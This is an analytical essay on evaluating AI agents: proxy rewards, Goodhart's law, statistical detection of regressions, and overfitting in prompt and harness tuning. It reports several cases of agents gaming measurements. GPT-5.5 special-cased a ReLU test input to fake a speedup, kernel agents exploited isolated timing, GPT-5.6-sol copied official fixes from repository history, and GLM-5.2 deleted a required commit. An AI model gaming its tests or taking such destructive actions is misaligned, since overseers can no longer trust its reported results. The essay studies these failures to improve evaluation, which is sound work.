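Leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about her attic, bedroom and kitchen. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never scores a worse result above a better one, though it may score them equally. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though she would prefer to have those two clean.

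Safe proxies are rare, however. If the agent can follow any policy, including random mixtures, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. Each expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and when two such rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. With a finite set of policies, some useful proxies are safe. A shop that compares two versions may therefore have a safe proxy, but trying hundreds of prompts gives it more chances to find one that raises the score and lowers the true value.

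### Goodhart's law in the refund shop

The definition establishes only that a bad choice exists, and says nothing about how likely a team is to make it. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, three of which could easily affect the refund agent:

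- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. If that difference is random and varies as much as the goal itself, a version that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better.
- **Extremal:** the relationship breaks down at extreme values. The agent might go from 90 seconds to 60 by no longer looking up the same order twice, which costs nothing, but from 60 to 30 by skipping the identity check.
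- **Causal:** changing the measure directly need not change the goal. Tickets usually close because the agent has solved the problem, so the shop might treat closed tickets as a measure of success. If it then closes every ticket automatically after ten minutes, the count rises and no customer is better off.

The remaining variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires somebody with different goals, such as a contractor the shop pays per closed ticket. The combined score can go wrong even when there is no such person and the agent isn't trying to cheat.

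### Faster kernels that didn't speed up training

In an earlier study appended to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents try to speed up 43 GPU kernels used in neural networks. Each kernel is a small program that performs one part of a calculation on a graphics processor. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 and had 100 steps per attempt. At each step an agent edited the code, timed the kernel in isolation, and used the result to choose which version to develop further. The researchers separately measured how fast full models trained with the kernels. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the kernel ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training.

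As the agents kept working, the gap between success on the isolated measure and success in training widened from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, according to the results section. The abstract gives the same figures as the percentage of reward hacking. These descriptions agree only if every kernel that sped up training was also faster in isolation, and neither explains why 57.8% is below the overall 73.8%. Some growth was to be expected, because a kernel can't show a misleading gain until the agent has made it faster, and many probably weren't faster by step 10.

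Zhao and colleagues also tried having the agent review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. Doing this after every improvement lowered the exploitation rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. Reviewing at random lowered it to 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of review, but left it at about 80% when the chance was 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work when 10% and 20% don't, so luck may explain part of the benefit.

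### Whether this was reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking. They apply the label whenever the kernel is faster in isolation and training is no faster, or the training test fails. That rule also catches honest work on unimportant kernels. If a kernel takes up a share *p* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, training becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 20% of the time makes training 11% faster. If the kernel takes 0.2% of the time, the gain is 0.1%. With random variation of 1% (one standard deviation) in the measured training speed, a gain that small would look like no gain 46% of the time.

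Failed training tests are also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues count both disabling gradients and specialising a kernel to a narrow set of input shapes as exploits. Disabling gradients would make a kernel useless for training, but *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats specialising to shapes as a legitimate optimisation.

The label is also broader than the formal definitions. Skalse and colleagues require the true measure to get worse, but a kernel that leaves training speed unchanged only fails to help. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also excludes that kernel, because it defines reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than a baseline policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a better description. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal,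 from a strong one, where it is harmful. The 73.8% figure includes both useless and harmful optimisations.

Other researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for tricks such as writing a kernel and never running it. It uses "lazy optimization" for correct code that speeds up a trivial step and leaves the slow ones alone. On one set of problems, 30.6% of the kernels from an earlier system, AutoTriton, were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, also reported this kind of lazy optimization but classed it as reward hacking.

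GPT-5.5 exploited a test of ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test used only non-negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test's input shape and returned the numbers unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues added tests with negated, larger and smaller inputs, and also compared kernels with a faster, more realistic baseline version of the standard software. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, meaning its kernels were on average slower than the software they were supposed to beat. The original, slower baseline affected 21.2% of the problems, and exploits of the test inputs affected 11.6%. The 11.6% may be too high, because the extra tests can also catch honest numerical errors.

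We can't use these figures to split up the 73.8%, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested kernels in isolation and didn't let the models revise their work. But the figures do make it likely that much of the apparent progress on kernels comes from an unrealistic comparison, and less of it from cheating. Measuring each kernel's share of training time would help settle the question for Zhao and colleagues' study. If training speeds up about as much as the formula predicts, the agent did honest work on the wrong kernel, and the team should choose a slower part of the program. If the kernel fails or training slows down, the team needs better tests.

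### When speed is worth having

Users do want speed, which is why Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort. Sun and colleagues add waiting time to the provider's charge:

full cost = API charge + hourly wage × tokens generated / (3,600 × tokens per second).

For GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the full cost at every setting compared. This share assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, which seems too pessimistic for long tasks. But the formula also leaves out the time tools take to run, which makes its estimate of waiting too low.

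More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs overstates this result, because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and ties were rare, at least 21 of the 36 would show equal or lower accuracy about 20% of the time. "High" effort was only 4,096 tokens for the Anthropic models, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

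Later work found more benefit from higher reasoning effort. Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models on four benchmarks and found that the models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, though they often failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, for a total of 73 out of 89. The study ran each agent task only once per setting, and a check with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning makes an agent worse at a particular task.

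Sometimes a run shows why more effort led to failure. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the grader required it to keep. A lower-effort run passed.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort comes from copying. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the repository history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

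The evidence that higher effort raises cost is clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, higher settings cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the agent made almost twice as many calls to the model. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that more effort improved only some measures of quality, and more expensive runs by the same agent were not consistently better.

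Lowering reasoning effort can also raise costs. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 model calls per task instead of 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. A team can't tell from the settings' names which is best, so it has to measure success and cost on its own tasks.

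### Cost per correct result

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 90% of the time, a correct result costs about $0.11. The measure is infinite for an agent that never succeeds, however fast it is. By contrast, an agent that instantly fails every task gets 0.30 on the shop's combined score.

This works when someone can recognise a failed attempt and try again without further loss. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if the first attempt fails a correctness check. On Terminal-Bench, the policy raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% at the highest fixed effort to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. The comparison favours the policy, because it allows a second attempt after a failure and the fixed setting does not. For four of the eight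 models, both success and cost rose on Terminal-Bench. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that many deployed agents have no reliable check to trigger the retry.

A refund agent can't retry after paying the wrong person. If the new version costs $0.05 per attempt, its cost per correct result is only $0.06, about half that of the old version. The shop should add the damage *L* that each failure does:

cost per correct result = (cost per attempt + failure rate × L) / success rate.

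If each failure does $5 of damage, the old version costs about $0.67 per correct result and the new one $1.01. The old version is cheaper whenever a failure does more than $0.65 of damage.

### Separate figures and a floor for correctness

Reporting success, time and cost separately avoids having to decide in advance how heavily to weigh failure. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the frontier, which consists of the agents that no alternative or mixture of alternatives beats on accuracy for the same money. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. In one comparison, two web agents cost $171 and $1,577 to test, but their accuracy differed by just two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues report token counts as well as dollars because prices change quickly. They don't report speed because running many trials in parallel distorted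 the timings.

Separate figures make a loss visible, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Both versions of the refund agent would be on the frontier, since one is more accurate and the other is faster. OpenAI had both its testers' doubts and its A/B results, and still released GPT-4o.

A minimum success rate solves this problem by letting speed count only after correctness is good enough. The shop could require a 90% success rate and choose the fastest version that meets it, which would rule out the new version. KernelBench-Verified applies a similar rule to individual kernels, excluding from its speed figures any kernel that fails one of the extra correctness tests. Measuring only speed and correctness would still miss memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's kernels needed more memory than the standard software.

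The shop has to apply the floor to a version's overall success rate, because applying the rule to each trial is not enough. *Dr. Kernel* trains its model with a reward of 1 for a correct kernel plus its speedup, capped at 3, and nothing for an incorrect kernel. A correct kernel that is no faster earns 2 and one that is three times as fast earns 4, so a model could be correct half as often and earn the same average. That matters less for kernels, because a programmer can test them and discard the bad ones before use. If the shop gave speed points only to successful trials, its average score would still rise from about 0.74 to 0.76 with the new version, assuming successful and failed trials take equally long.

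It also has to be a fixed level, because if the shop lets each release be one point worse than the last, ten releases can lose ten points without breaking the rule. Because a success rate measured on 120 trials is imprecise, a version exactly as good as the old one would miss a 90% floor about 42% of the time. The shop therefore needs to allow a margin for chance. A non-inferiority test can do this by checking whether any loss is smaller than a stated amount.

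## How averages and noise conceal a real drop

A team that judges releases by success rate alone can miss a regression. A new version usually solves some tasks that the old one failed, and these gains offset the tasks it breaks in the average. Results also vary from run to run, so a small but real drop in the average can look like chance.

### Gains and negative flips

A negative flip is a task that the old version passed and the new version fails. A gain is the reverse. Tasks on which the two versions agree don't affect the comparison, so

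change in pass rate = (gains − negative flips) / number of tasks.

Suppose the refund agent passes 36 of 40 tasks before and after a change to its prompt. The new version may pass the same 36 tasks, or the change may have fixed four tasks and broken four others. In the second case, the agent fails a ninth of the tasks it used to handle, but the pass rate is 90% either way.

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) counted gains and negative flips for skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent can load when needed. The study tested three pairings of a model with a harness on 486 office tasks (94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits). Each pairing did every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. Compared with the runs without skills, the libraries produced 553 gains and 324 negative flips, so the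 flips cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library caused negative flips on both sets of tasks.

The worst case was the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the spreadsheet tasks, using a skill library written with OpenAI's skill-creation tool. With the library, the agent failed 41 of the 248 tasks it had solved without skills, or about one in six. It also solved 45 tasks it had previously failed, so its pass rate rose from 63.3% to 64.3%, which a dashboard would show as a slight improvement.

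The counts can also explain why one library does better than another. On the Treasury questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 10, 11 and 12 tasks with the three libraries and lost 2, 4 and 7. The library with the fewest gains had the best overall result because it also had the fewest losses.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found similar offsetting when GPT-5 rewrote the prompts of smaller models. On a legal test of 49 questions, one rewritten prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the score fell by only one question although 17 answers changed. In five of their nine configurations, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change.

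### Running the same version twice

Tank and Nama acknowledge that they ran each condition only once, so they can't tell how many of the 324 negative flips the skills caused. Even an agent that hasn't changed will produce both gains and negative flips. If it succeeds on a task with probability *p* under both versions, the chance of a negative flip is p × (1 − p), and the chance of a gain is the same. That is 9% for a task with a 90% success rate and 25% for one with a 50% rate.

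The missing control is a count of the flips between two runs of the old version. If there are 30 negative flips between those runs and 41 between the old version and the new one, the change probably caused about 11 of the 41, though that estimate is uncertain.

*AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) tested two agents that fill in insurance forms for genetic tests, running each agent three times on the same 180 cases. The agent has to submit the form if the patient's record is sound and stop if it contains an error. The overall score looked very stable, with a standard deviation below one percentage point for both agents, but 19 cases changed outcome across the three runs for one agent and 24 for the other. Each of those cases differs in two of the three pairs of runs, so an average of about 13 cases changed between any two runs for the first agent and 16 for the second, or 7% and 9%.

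In Tank and Nama's comparisons, about 20% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail. If their agents were as variable as Arora and Liu's, chance would explain between a third and a half of those flips. This is a rough guess because the agents and tasks were different, but it makes it likely that the skills caused some, but not all, of the 324 losses.

Mitra and Mahmud also ran a small control, testing an unchanged prompt twice on 42 questions. One answer flipped, compared with ten after an edit to a different starting prompt. One flip in 42 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, or about five flips, so the edit probably changed some of the answers.

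Repeating a suite once may not be enough to measure how much an agent's results vary. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents and found that results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest agent and 46% for Claude Sonnet. In an earlier round, the same Sonnet configuration's results had varied on only 25% of the 87 tasks from which the 50 were taken.

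The lack of a control also weakens some of Tank and Nama's explanations. They argue that a skill can change an agent's answer even if the agent never opens it, because the skill's description is always in the context. In their main example, Sonnet had to calculate an average customs-duty rate. Without skills, it answered 37.7% and passed. With each of the three libraries, it answered 38.8% and failed, though it never opened a skill. But all three comparisons use the same single run without skills, so the results would look the same if 38.8% were Sonnet's usual answer and that one run was lucky. A few more runs without skills would help distinguish between these explanations.

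A similar problem arises when a team builds a regression suite from tasks that the agent has passed once. Suppose the shop tries 100 tasks, each with a 90% success rate, and keeps the 90 that pass. If it runs the same agent on those 90 again, about 81 will pass, and the pass rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to 90%. The shop can avoid this by measuring the old version again after choosing the tasks.

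Repeated trials also help identify which negative flips are real. If a task passes three times with the old version and fails three times with the new one, the new version has probably broken it, but a task whose success rate stayed at 50% will produce the same result once in 64 tries. With five trials of each version, this happens once in 1,024. The shop can save money by rerunning only the tasks that flipped, as long as it reruns them on both versions and counts only the new trials.

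### How many trials a small drop needs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the total score varies between repeated runs. They ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

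The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is typically about three standard deviations, so most runs are closer to the average than these figures suggest. But if single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a three-point drop from one run to another is weak evidence of a regression. A single task can also strongly affect the difference between two configurations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on one of them. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether that lead would last.

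The number of trials needed to detect a drop depends on how large the drop is. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% to 77%, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The calculation goes as follows.

1. With *n* independent trials per version, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / n] = √(0.337 / n).
2. A drop counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors.
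3. For the observed drop to exceed that limit 80% of the time, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
4. Three points must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, so n = 2.80² × 0.337 / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The shop's 120 trials per version would detect this drop only about 8% of the time. With that many trials, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the success rate fell from 80% to about 64% or lower. Halving the size of the drop roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, so detecting a 1.5-point drop would take about 11,500.

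At $0.10 per trial, running 2,900 trials on each version costs the shop $580, which it might accept for a major release. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15, and at those prices the same comparison would cost $29,000 to $87,000.

### Comparing the versions task by task

The figure of 2,900 assumes that the two sets of trials are independent. If both versions do the same tasks, they will usually both pass the easy ones and both fail the hard ones, which reduces the noise in the comparison. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, takes advantage of this by using only the tasks that one version passed and the other failed.

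If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. Two methods agree on 11 of them, and on the other nine the new method fixes eight and breaks one. The test leaves out the 11 and calculates how often nine coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to one. That happens 3.9% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. A split at least as uneven as MiniMax's 45 gains and 41 losses would occur by chance about 75% of the time.

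If *f* is the share of tasks that flip and *N* is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rate is about √(f / N) when the versions are equally good. For a model that scores about 50% with a flip rate of 10%, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version of the paired test to check whether techniques for running models more cheaply had made them worse. In one case, storing part of a model's calculations at lower precision had lowered accuracy by 0.79%, and the test showed that a result that extreme would arise by chance about 1 time in 59,000.

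The table applies this to the fall from 80% to 77%, with each version doing every task once.

| Tasks that flip | Negative flips | Gains | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.8% (unrelated results) | 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 870 |
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 430 |

Pairing saves about 40% of the work at a flip rate of 20%, which is about the average in Tank and Nama's comparisons, and 85% at a flip rate of 5%. Agents tend to gain less from pairing than models that answer single questions, because agents' long runs add more random flips. Running each task several times and comparing its average success rate under the two versions removes some of that noise. But the shop can't enter three trials of one task into McNemar's test as three separate tasks, because trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together and the test would overstate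 the evidence.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, since they add cost without affecting the test. This makes sense when testing lower numerical precision, which mostly changes answers that were already close calls. It would be risky for the refund agent, because a task that has passed 100 times in a row may start failing every time if someone deletes a sentence from the prompt. The suite would miss that failure if the task had been removed.

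### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

Many teams block a release only if the new version is significantly worse. Under this rule, a worse version is more likely to pass a small suite than a large one. With 120 trials, a version that has lost three points passes about 92% of the time.

An agent can get worse even when its score stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions both pass 85% of 500 tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 2.26 percentage points. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 times that, so the new version could be as much as 3.7 points worse. Equal scores therefore don't rule out a loss like the 3% that Anthropic eventually measured from its length limit. If both versions did the same 500 tasks and got different results on 10% of them, the limit would be 2.3 points.

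A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. Before running the suite, the team chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept. It releases the new version only if the confidence limit rules out a larger loss. With a margin of three points, the tie at 85% would fail the test with independent results and pass it with the paired ones. Noise now makes approval less likely, so the team has a reason to run enough trials. To have an 80% chance of approving a version that is exactly as good as the old one, the shop would need about 1,750 independent trials per version, or about 690 paired tasks with a flip rate of 10%.

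Choosing the margin is a business decision. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a day and each failure costs $5, every percentage point costs $50 a day, and a three-point margin allows a loss of up to $150 a day. But the margin applies only to the average, so a version that always fails one of the 40 tasks could still fall within it.

### Inconclusive results and sequential tests

Bhardwaj adds a third test verdict, "inconclusive", for when there is too little evidence to pass or fail a version. To check an agent against a minimum success rate, he calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its trials. After 50 trials the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and after 100 from about 83% to 94%, so both results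 are inconclusive. After 200 trials it runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, so the agent passes.

His rule for comparing two versions is weaker. The new version passes if the drop isn't significant and the test was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a drop of a chosen size. Suppose that size is three points and the shop runs 2,300 trials per version, which gives a one-sided test 80% power. An observed drop of 1.9 points falls just short of significance, so the version passes, even though the true loss could be as large as 3.9 points. The same version would fail a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin.

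If a team responds to an inconclusive result by running more trials, checking for significance after each batch and stopping at the first significant result, it will raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Rerunning a failing suite until it passes can hide a real drop. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing on any one night, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three nights.

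Sequential tests allow a team to check after every trial without this problem. Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

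- Each success subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.90 / 0.80.
- Each failure adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.20 / 0.10.
- The agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test. (Bhardwaj's example gives 34 trials for the 80% case, but his formula gives 54.) If the true rate is 85%, the test takes about 78 trials on average. A team with a limited budget can set a maximum number of trials and call the result inconclusive if the total is still between the two limits.

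Stopping early reduces how much of the agent's behaviour the suite tests. If the shop stops after 20 successes, at least 20 of its 40 tasks haven't run, and one of those may be the only task with a sale item. The shop should run every task at least once before stopping. It should also run the tasks in random order, or the agent could pass too soon on a group of easy tasks at the beginning.

### Faults that affect few sessions

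An average can also hide a serious fault that affects few users. Suppose a bug cuts the success rate from 80% to 40%, but only for customers who return after a long break, who account for 5% of sessions. The overall success rate falls by 0.05 × 40 = 2 percentage points, from 80% to 78%. Detecting that fall would take about 6,500 independent trials per version.

Detecting the fault among returning customers, a subset that testers would call a slice, takes only about 25 trials per version because the drop there is 40 points. If the shop drew sessions at random, it would need about 500 to get 25 with returning customers. It can get the same 25 trials with far fewer runs by writing tasks about returning customers. A suite of 40 tasks that matched real traffic would have just two such tasks, or six trials, and the expected number of passes would drop from about five to about two, which could easily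 happen by chance.

Arora and Liu's results show how hard it can be to infer performance on each type of case from an average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 32% on their insurance forms, the average of its success rates on valid forms and flawed records. It correctly stopped on 64% of the flawed records but completed none of the 39 valid forms correctly. If its success rate had fallen to zero on flawed records and risen to 64% on valid forms, its score would still have been 32%.

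Checking more slices produces more false alarms. Bhardwaj corrects for the same problem across tasks with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which also works for slices. With 20 slices and an overall threshold of 5%, the slice with the strongest evidence of a drop must be significant at 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%. If it is, the slice with the next strongest evidence must be significant at 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. The stricter threshold raises the number of trials needed per slice from about 25 to about 45. The shop should also choose the slices before seeing the results, because anyone who searches long enough will find some group of sessions that did badly by chance.

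### At least one success or every success

Whether a suite reveals a small drop can depend on whether it reports pass@k (at least one of k trials succeeds) or pass^k (all k trials succeed). If the success rate per trial falls from 95% to 90%, failures double, but pass@3 falls only from 99.99% to 99.9%. A suite of 40 tasks would probably have a pass@3 score of 100% both before and after the drop. By contrast, pass^3 falls from 86% to 73%.

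The gap between the two measures can be large for real agents. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, a coding agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved an estimated 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

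Bjarnason and colleagues estimate these rates from a larger number of trials. If a task passes in *c* of *m* trials, the estimates for *k* attempts are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *m*. A task that passes seven of ten trials has an estimated pass@3 of 1 − 1/120, or 99%, and a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%. Simply cubing 70% would give 34%, which is too high on average because it treats the observed rate as exact. The team then averages the estimates over all tasks.

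A 13-point drop in pass^3 is easier to notice than a five-point drop in the success rate, but it isn't stronger evidence. With three trials on each of 40 tasks, and the same success rate on every task, the five-point drop is about 1.5 standard errors. The 13-point drop is about 1.4, because grouping the trials leaves 40 results instead of 120. So the shop needs just as many trials to tell a regression from chance.

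Pass^3 can even improve when an agent starts failing some tasks every time. Suppose the old agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of the 40 tasks. The new one always succeeds on 36 of them and always fails the other four, which all involve sale items. The average success rate stays at 90%, and pass^3 rises from 73% to 90%. Only pass@3 gets worse, falling from 99.9% to 90%. A list of each task's success rate would show directly that four tasks had gone from 90% to zero.

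## What happens when a system is tuned to its own tests

The statistical tests above compare an old version with a new one on tasks that weren't used to develop either, but teams seldom work that way. The shop's engineers run the same 40 tasks on every prompt they try, keep the prompt with the highest score, and rewrite whatever failed. The more often they do this, the less reliably the score predicts how the agent will treat real customers. The score can rise by luck or because the agent now fits those 40 tasks, and either can hide a regression.

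### Picking the best of many equal prompts

Suppose the shop writes 16 prompts for the refund agent, and the agent's true success rate is 80% with each of them. The shop runs each prompt for 120 trials and keeps the one with the highest measured success rate. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 120), or 3.7 percentage points. The highest of 16 such rates is on average about 1.77 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning prompt will show a success rate of about 86%.

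| Equal prompts tried | Winner's average score, 120 trials each | Winner's average score, 1,200 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 84% | 81% |
| 16 | 86% | 82% |
| 100 | 89% | 83% |

If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with its current prompt and only 77% of the time with each of the 16 new ones, the highest test score among the new prompts will still be about 84% on average, and it will exceed 80% about 96% of the time. The shop would then switch to a worse prompt while its dashboard showed an improvement of nearly four points.

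Running the winning prompt again on the same tasks would reveal luck in the trials, because a second set of 120 would average 77%. But the winner is also likely to be a prompt that happens to suit the shop's 40 tasks better than it suits other requests. It would keep that advantage in every rerun, so only new tasks can reveal it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this problem "the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking". They argue that a team should estimate how well its whole tuning procedure does on fresh tasks, rather than report the winning candidate's score.

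An inflated score can also block a good change. If the shop has recorded 86% for a prompt that really achieves 80%, a new prompt that achieves 83% will look like a regression.

### Automatic prompt tuning

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this inflation in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The models sorted questions by type, sorted bank customers' queries and solved school maths problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best new version if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

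With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, loops with 16 selection questions raised their score on those questions by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. A product that has been on the market for a year is probably in this later phase, so the loops that started from a good instruction are more relevant to it. In those loops, with 16 questions, the reported gain on question types was 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and the reported gain on bank queries was 14.1 points while held-out accuracy didn't change.

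GEPA, an established tool, had the same problem. It improves a prompt by having a model study the prompt's failures, and returns the version with the best validation score. On the bank queries with 16 validation questions, the gain measured by that score was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they don't have this problem.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final instructions. Requiring a significant result on McNemar's test lost most of the available gain on question types. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain.

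Hu and Tang didn't test agents. An agent's results vary more from run to run, so their model predicts more inflation for agents with the same number of questions. But each of their loops tried 80 rewrites, and a team that edits its prompt by hand may need a year to try that many.

### Fitting the tasks

A system can also fit its tests because of narrow fixes rather than luck. If an agent fails a test task because it paid cash for a kettle on sale, an engineer might add a sentence about kettles to the prompt. The agent then passes the task but still pays cash for toasters on sale. Automatic tuners can make the same mistake, since they also read the failed runs before proposing a change.

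In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly revise their own harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the researchers tuned and tested on the same tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they tuned on 45 tasks, chose a harness using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34, the average was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

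The researchers take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but that seems too strong. The gain on the tuning tasks was only 2.1 points, and in a single run each of the 34 held-out tasks is worth 2.9 points. The tuned harness may have had very little effect. There is also evidence that tuning can work. *Raven* (2026), a paper promoting self-improving harnesses, reports higher success on held-out tasks in all seven benchmarks it covers. But *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes earlier studies as finding that gains shrink or vanish on new tasks. A team can't tell from the tuning score whether its own gains will carry over to new tasks.

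Coding agents tune their code to tests within a single task when they revise it until the tests pass. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues studied this on 449 real software problems. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, to generate a patch for each problem and a test based on the problem's description. At first 229 patches passed their generated test, but 50 of these (22%) failed the project's hidden tests.

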